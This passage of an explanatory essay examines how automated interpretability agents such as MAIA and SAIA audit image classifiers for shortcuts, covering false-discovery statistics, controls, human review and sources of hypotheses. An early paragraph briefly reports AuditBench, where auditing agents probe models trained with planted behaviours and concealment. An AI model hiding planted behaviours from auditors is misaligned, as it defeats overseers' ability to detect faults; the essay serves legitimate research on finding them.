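Scores from single pictures are also noisy. If scores for the same scene had a standard deviation of 0.15 between pictures, a picture with an attribute that has no effect would still score at least 0.20 higher than a picture without it about 17% of the time. Averaging five pictures for each would reduce this to about 2%. SAIA's documentation includes a sample program that generates the same scene five times and averages the scores, while MAIA's sample programs use one picture per condition.

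When one of SAIA's conclusions fails, the next set of instructions attributes it to "a fellow scientist". This may also reduce confirmation bias by making SAIA more likely to abandon the conclusion, but Li and colleagues don't test whether the wording matters.

Agents can also misread good evidence. In AuditBench, one planted behaviour makes a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. Steering models towards honesty caused a different error, because the steered models often produced confessions of faults they didn't have, which the agents then investigated. This lowered the agents' success rate by 11 percentage points on the document-trained models with weaker concealment training.

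### Ten tries with 20 images

An agent that tests many ideas on few images will sometimes get a good result by luck. An explanation that amounts to a coin toss on each image is right about at least 15 of 20 with probability

P = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.021

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 20. For ten independent tries, the chance of at least one such success is

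1 − (1 − 0.021)¹⁰ ≈ 0.19

The next table gives the same calculation for other pass marks. The last column is for a hypothetical audit of a 1,000-class classifier with no dependencies, in which the agent tries ten explanations for every class.

| Images right out of 20 | One explanation | At least one of ten | Classes with a false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 or more | 5.8% | 45% | 448 |
| 15 or more | 2.1% | 19% | 189 |
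| 16 or more | 0.6% | 5.8% | 58 |
| 17 or more | 0.1% | 1.3% | 13 |

These figures are illustrative, not SAIA's actual error rate. SAIA's check compares averages, and most of its runs need far fewer than ten tries. Its conclusions are also not independent, since each draws on the failure of the one before it. On the other hand, SAIA tests many hypotheses in its first stage, and only a few conclusions reach the check.

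Choosing the best of several attempts also inflates the score. In the same illustration, the best of ten useless explanations would be right on about 13 of the 20 images on average, but on only about 10 of 20 new images.

### How to confirm a hypothesis

Someone who wants to confirm that CLIP relies on laboratories could start by writing down the claim, the expected direction and the smallest effect that would matter. The test then needs inputs that were not used to suggest the claim or choose it over others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly says that explanations from agents that observe only behaviour are valuable if they predict what a model does on inputs held back from the investigation.

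Testing a reported failure broadly is better than testing it on a small selection of images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) contrasts a model's accuracy on all pictures of tennis rackets without people with its accuracy on 20 pictures that an algorithm returned, and describes the first as much more informative. For the scientist claim, a broad test would use all suitable photographs in a collection. The photographs would need to be labelled, and rare attributes may have too few examples.

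To separate the effect of the coat from that of the room, the tester needs four groups of images: coats in laboratories, ordinary clothes in laboratories, coats elsewhere and ordinary clothes elsewhere. If only the coat matters, moving the scientist out of the laboratory without changing the clothes will have little effect. The tester can use photographs as well as generated images, but may struggle to find enough photographs of the less common combinations.

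The tester should also make several edits for the same attribute, such as replacing the laboratory with an office, a library or a field, and adding a laboratory to pictures taken elsewhere. If only one of these edits changes the score, the cause may be that edit rather than the laboratory. Making three edits per attribute instead of one triples the number of edited images needed.

A person or a model then has to check the pairs for other changes. A model should see both pictures but not the hypothesis, like MAIA's image describer. As with the corgis on beaches, a control edit that replaces one laboratory with another shows how much editing alone changes the score. Strict checks also reject some usable pairs, especially when the attribute is hard to change on its own.

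The statistical threshold should account for every hypothesis the agent tried, including those it dropped. With the Bonferroni correction, ten hypotheses lower a 5% threshold to 0.5%, which raises the pass mark from 15 to 17 of 20 images. This makes real dependencies easier to miss, since a true explanation that is right about 75% of images would reach 15 about 62% of the time but 17 only about 23% of the time. With 60 images, the pass mark at the 0.5% threshold would be 41, and the same explanation would reach it about 91% of the time. If more images are easy to obtain, the agent can therefore apply the correction and still detect most dependencies of this strength.

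Finally, the report should give the size of the effect and a range of uncertainty, because with enough images even a trivial difference will pass a significance test. SAIA's finding about wine glasses had a gap of only 0.01 on real photographs. That gap might be real but too small to matter in practice. For a pedestrian detector, a more useful figure would be how many more people it misses when there is no crosswalk.

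The whole method needs a control too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running an interpretability method on randomised versions of a model and comparing the scores:

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of randomised models and k is the number whose explanations score at least as well as the one under test. If 3 of 99 randomised models matched SAIA's result on CLIP, p would be 0.04. At SAIA's published costs, 99 full runs would take up to about $300 and one to two weeks on a single graphics card.

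A network with random weights can't recognise scientists, however, so this comparison may be too easy. Li and colleagues could make a closer one with SAIA's benchmark by setting the planted effect to zero, running SAIA with its usual instructions and counting how often it still reported a dependency. The underlying object detector might have dependencies of its own, so someone would have to test those reports on new images before calling them false.

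### Supervision and self-reflection

Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded in 2024 that MAIA needs people to catch confirmation bias and faulty images. A year later, Li and colleagues wrote that SAIA's self-reflection helps reduce errors and biases in its tools. SAIA also had a newer backbone than the original MAIA, which may account for some of its improvement.

The evidence for Li and colleagues' claim is mostly about errors that are easy to see. In the test with blank image prompts, an unrelated picture is much easier to notice than a laboratory picture with an extra lab coat. SAIA noticed some of the problems in that test during its ordinary experiments and others during self-reflection, but the paper doesn't report the two separately or give a figure for an agent without self-reflection.

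Their test on the tie detector used a more realistic bias. The biased generator didn't hide a real dependency, but the test doesn't show whether a biased generator could create a false one. To test that, they would need a detector that ignores gender and a generator that draws men in offices and women in kitchens. If the detector scored office pictures higher, SAIA might wrongly report that it prefers men.

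Self-reflection should catch false conclusions that rest on a chance feature of one image, because new images are unlikely to repeat it. It is less likely to catch those caused by a bias that image generators share, since it also tests with generated images. SAIA compares its results with real exemplars when a conclusion fails this check, but if a false conclusion passes, the run ends without that comparison.

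Human supervision therefore still seems necessary before anyone acts on a finding. People make mistakes too, but they can ask for a control that the agent didn't think of, or notice that every scientist in the laboratory pictures is wearing a coat. At 30 minutes per finding, reviewing a 1,000-class audit with one finding per class would take 500 hours, so a team would probably have to start with the failures that could do the most harm.

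## Which shortcuts are hard for an agent to reach?

Stricter checks catch false reports, but they can't reveal a shortcut that the agent never considered. To report a real one, an agent has to propose the right attribute, produce inputs that vary it, and recognise the effect in the scores. Suppose the chance of proposing the attribute is 0.2, the chance of then producing suitable inputs is 0.6, and the chance of then recognising the effect is 0.8. The chance of success is

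0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.10

These numbers are invented for illustration. With perfect test images and no mistakes in reading the results, the total would rise only to 0.2. Doubling the first chance to 0.4 without changing the other two would raise it to 0.19.

Running the agent again may not help. If each run had an independent 0.2 chance of proposing the attribute, five runs would find the shortcut about 40% of the time. But the 0.2 could instead mean that the backbone can propose one shortcut in five and never the other four, in which case more runs would not raise the rate above 0.2. Real agents are probably somewhere in between, because copies of the same backbone tend to propose similar attributes.

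Few experiments measure these steps separately. Arcuschin and colleagues' test on planted biases comes close to separating the last two from the first, since their pipeline had already proposed the concepts. SAIA's benchmark scores combine all three.

### A source tag on pictures of horses

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 Flickr photographs used to test recognition of 20 types of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patterns of edges in the image and computes a weighted sum. The network did much better overall, with an average precision of 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses they were almost level, at 81.60% and 80.45%, so the scores did not reveal that the two were using different evidence.

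The researchers explained individual decisions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method works backwards through a classifier and divides its score f(x) among the pixels, so that the contributions R add up to the score:

f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

A heatmap of the contributions shows which parts of the picture raised the score. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition had missed the tags for many years.

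An overlapping team confirmed the shortcut by experiment in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). They cut the tag out of a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier's output changed from car to horse. Because the heatmap highlighted the corner, nobody had to think of watermarks first.

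An agent like MAIA would have had trouble with the first step. MAIA takes its exemplars from ImageNet, where horse pictures may not have these tags. Even with exemplars from PASCAL VOC, a language model that described what the pictures share would probably mention horses, riders and hurdles before small print in a corner. MAIA's tools also highlight important regions for single units but not for class scores, so it would lack the clue that the researchers had.

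If the agent did suspect the tag, a text-to-image tool might not give it a reliable test. The tool could draw a horse with lettering in the corner, but this classifier responds to fine edge patterns, and garbled lettering might not have the same effect as the real tag. The agent could then reject a correct hypothesis. Copying the tag from one photograph to another avoids this problem and takes a few lines of Python, if the agent's environment allows it.

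The third step would be easy, since a car classified as a horse is hard to overlook. But SAIA would not run that test, because it looks only at pictures that contain the object.

Papers have discussed this case for a decade, so an agent built on one of today's backbones could propose watermarks by recalling it, which nobody could have done in 2015.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a second shortcut that would be even harder for an agent to reach. The neural network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the training photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. Around aeroplanes this usually produced a plain blue strip, which the network learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Square generated images need no padding, so an agent that tests a classifier with them could run hundreds of experiments without varying the padding.

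### Shortcuts that are hard to see or name

Some shortcuts are invisible in the picture. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels. These traces can predict what a picture shows. For example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

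To test whether models learn such links, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 different JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They trained models on versions in which different shares of the images followed the assignment. As the link got stronger, the models did worse on the original test images and better on test images with the same link. Ordinary ImageNet has a much weaker link, with a Cramér's V (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.047 for the standard version and 0.067 for a larger one. Models trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to the traces.

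An agent could propose "JPEG quality" and test it by recompressing pictures, but nothing visible in the exemplars would suggest the idea. Generated images are also a poor way to test for camera traces, because no camera took them. An agent could find a better lead by comparing the settings recorded in the image files with the subject model's scores.

An agent may have no words for part of this shortcut. Models trained with the JPEG link also got better at detecting resizing, camera make and aperture, although the researchers had linked none of these to the classes. Stojnić and colleagues infer that the models use a broad range of low-level traces rather than one attribute. An agent that reports "relies on JPEG quality" would then be only partly right.

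Combinations are hard to reach because there are many of them. A list of 30 attributes contains 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. At 20 images per test, checking every attribute alone would take 600 images, every pair 8,700 and every triple 81,200. An agent doesn't always need to guess the whole combination, since finding one attribute can lead it to the other. For SAIA, this worked much better on the AND models than on the OR models.

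### Where hypotheses can come from

The easiest source to use is the backbone's general knowledge. A language model can list likely shortcuts from the object's name alone, including ones that the available photographs don't contain, but this knowledge is mostly limited to what people have written about. *GH-ESD* (2025) combines it with evidence from the images. A language model generates possible ways an object detector might fail, a second process describes regions of the pictures, and a vision-language model checks which regions fit each possibility. The paper also introduces a benchmark in which experts grouped and labelled real failures of several detectors and a segmentation model. Because these failures weren't planted, they are a more realistic test, but the benchmark can include only the groups that the experts noticed.

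Exemplars can suggest attributes that the backbone would not have listed, as long as those attributes are visible and present in the dataset. Exemplars are more useful when compared with low-scoring inputs. This kind of comparison also revealed the reward model's preference for triple spaces.

#### Clusters of errors

Another approach starts from the subject model's mistakes. A program collects the inputs the model got wrong, turns each into a vector, groups similar vectors, and has a language model describe each group. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) also tries skipping the grouping step and having a language model read the right and wrong cases and describe the difference. These methods can find groups of failures that no one had thought to test for, such as errors on bicycles seen through fences.

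Earlier clustering methods can't find failures on inputs that their dataset lacks. *FailureAtlas* (2025) makes this criticism and instead writes new prompts to find what text-to-image models draw wrongly. For language models, *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from existing benchmarks, generates further questions and groups the failures. The number of groups correlated with a model's error rate at 0.864, which *ProbeLLM* takes as a sign that models with more errors fail in more varied ways. But a larger set of failures may also split into more groups even if the variety is the same.

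Shortcuts are harder to find from error clusters because a shortcut often produces the right answer, as Singla and Feizi pointed out in 2021. In PASCAL VOC, for example, the tag on some horse pictures helped the classifier get them right. The untagged horses it missed might form a cluster, but a description of that cluster would have to mention the tag, which those pictures lack.

Lapuschkin and colleagues avoided this problem by clustering heatmaps for all the pictures of a class, including those the classifier got right. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag on an upright picture, and a tag on a wide one. The same analysis exposed the aeroplane padding, which people had missed when they looked through the heatmaps of all 20 classes.

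#### Features inside the model

Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* is an early example of searching a model's internals. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units that contributed most to the class score, measured as a unit's average activation multiplied by its weight for that class. This selection method doesn't depend on errors, so it can find shortcuts that lead to right answers. Online workers looked at the five images that most activated each unit, along with heatmaps and versions altered to activate the unit more strongly, and judged whether the unit responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background.

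The workers marked 160 of the 1,160 units as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious unit. They only had to recognise an unrelated feature when they saw it, not think of it in advance. But the study covered only five of the 2,048 units for each class, and Singla and Feizi warn that it may miss cues with no particular location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate these. They turn a model's activations x into a much longer list of features f(x), most of which are zero for any one image, and then reconstruct the activations as x̂. Training minimises

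‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

where S measures how many features are active and λ sets the penalty for using them. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, extracted 24,576 features from CLIP. One responded to scenes of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. An auditor would hardly have put that paving pattern on a checklist. The feature shows what CLIP can represent, however, not that any decision depends on it. To test that, the researchers change one feature, rebuild the activations and see whether the output changes. When they did this with features for bird markings, the predicted species changed as expected.

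In *BlueGlass* (2025), people examined sparse features from Grounding DINO, the detector inside SAIA's benchmark models. One feature responded strongly to hands, and they interpreted this as a spurious correlation. They found it without having to suspect hands beforehand, but hands often appear with objects, so this is at most a new instance of a known kind of shortcut.

The features still need names, and naming them has some of the same limits as exemplars. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that sparse features of vision models reconstructed the activations well but remained "rather opaque". In a small user survey, its automated pipeline was better than people at describing features and predicting when those features would respond.

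Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automate more of the search. They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but also learns how features in one layer feed into later layers. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

w = (sum of s's output vectors for the layers between them) · (t's input vector)

The method flags a feature as a likely shortcut if the feature is strongly connected to a class but rarely active in pictures of that class. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds.

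Both shortcuts match earlier findings, so they are good evidence that the method works but not that it finds anything new. People still have to interpret the features. The rule can also miss shortcuts that accompany the object almost everywhere. Sky, for example, is strongly connected to aeroplanes and appears in most pictures of them, so the method would probably classify it as a legitimate feature.

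#### Comparing two models

Comparing a model before and after training can narrow the search to what the training changed. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* with language models that had learned to accept images. They started from a sparse autoencoder for the original language model and adapted it to the new model. They kept only the features that had changed direction most and responded to images, about 5% to 20% of the total, depending on the model.

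Nobody has to name a topic up to this point, so the tens of thousands of remaining features could include surprises. Batra and colleagues narrowed them down by choosing target datasets about spatial relations, reading text in images and unsafe requests. Removing single spatial features lowered accuracy on questions that matched the feature by 6% to 31% and barely affected accuracy on general questions about images. This is good evidence that the features matter for those skills, but the method doesn't search for unknown faults. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent for finding features in language models also needs the user to start by naming a topic, such as explosives. Comparing two models would also miss any shortcut they share.

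The next table gives estimates of whether each source would lead an agent to the horse tag in a neural network that had learned the same shortcut. The heatmap row instead reports what happened with the original classifier.

| Source of hypotheses | Would it suggest the tag? |
|---|---|
| Backbone's knowledge | Probably today, because the case is well known |
| Exemplars | Only if they include the tag and the description mentions it |
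| Clusters of errors | Unlikely, because tagged horses get the right answer |
| Clusters of heatmaps | Yes |
| Sparse features | If a feature responds to the tag and someone reads its label |
| Comparison of two models | If the other model learned from pictures without tags |

Giving an agent access to all six would not guarantee success. In AuditBench, agents often failed to act on good evidence from internal tools.

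### Do stronger models widen the search?

Better image tools mainly help with the second step, producing suitable inputs. They draw what the agent asks for, so they rarely supply the idea. A partial exception is the teddy bear example from Li and colleagues, in which SAIA got its better idea from chance differences between its test pictures. An image generator that added fewer unrequested details would make experiments cleaner but could remove some of these helpful differences unless the prompts varied more.

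A stronger backbone could help with all three steps. It may draw on knowledge of more kinds of shortcut, design better tests and interpret the results more carefully. The existing comparisons don't separate these benefits. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's win rates, for example, don't measure which backbone produced better ideas, because each backbone's revisions competed only against its own first attempt.

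*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) compares current models more directly. Its system labels sparse features with a language model, then suppresses or amplifies features to help a detector spot defects in images. GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model Gemma 4 31B agreed on 81.1% of the labels. Qwen3.5-27B agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 69.5% and with Gemma on 67.8%. The detector's score on clean images rose from 0.865 to 0.885 with GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, 0.890 with Gemma's and 0.879 with Qwen's.

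The best-known model did not always produce the best labels for this purpose, and different backbone models described the same features differently. Using several backbones might therefore widen the range of hypotheses more than upgrading one, although some of the differing descriptions must be wrong. The test covered only ten image categories, and the models labelled features they were given but did not run experiments.

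Nobody seems to have published a rerun of SAIA's benchmark, or of MAIA's test on the dog classifier, with a 2026 backbone. A useful rerun would plant new dependencies, since the old ones are public, and record every hypothesis the agent tried. It would also include a second condition that gives the agent the right attribute among several wrong ones, so that it only has to test them.

Suppose an older backbone finds the planted attribute in 30% of ordinary runs and confirms it in 60% of runs with the list, while a newer one finds it in 45% and confirms it in 90%. Dividing the first figure by the second roughly estimates how often each backbone proposes the attribute unaided, which is 50% for both. The newer backbone would then be much better at testing hypotheses but no better at proposing them. If it had instead scored 54% and 60%, it would be proposing the attribute in about 90% of runs,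 and nearly all the improvement would have come from a wider range of ideas.
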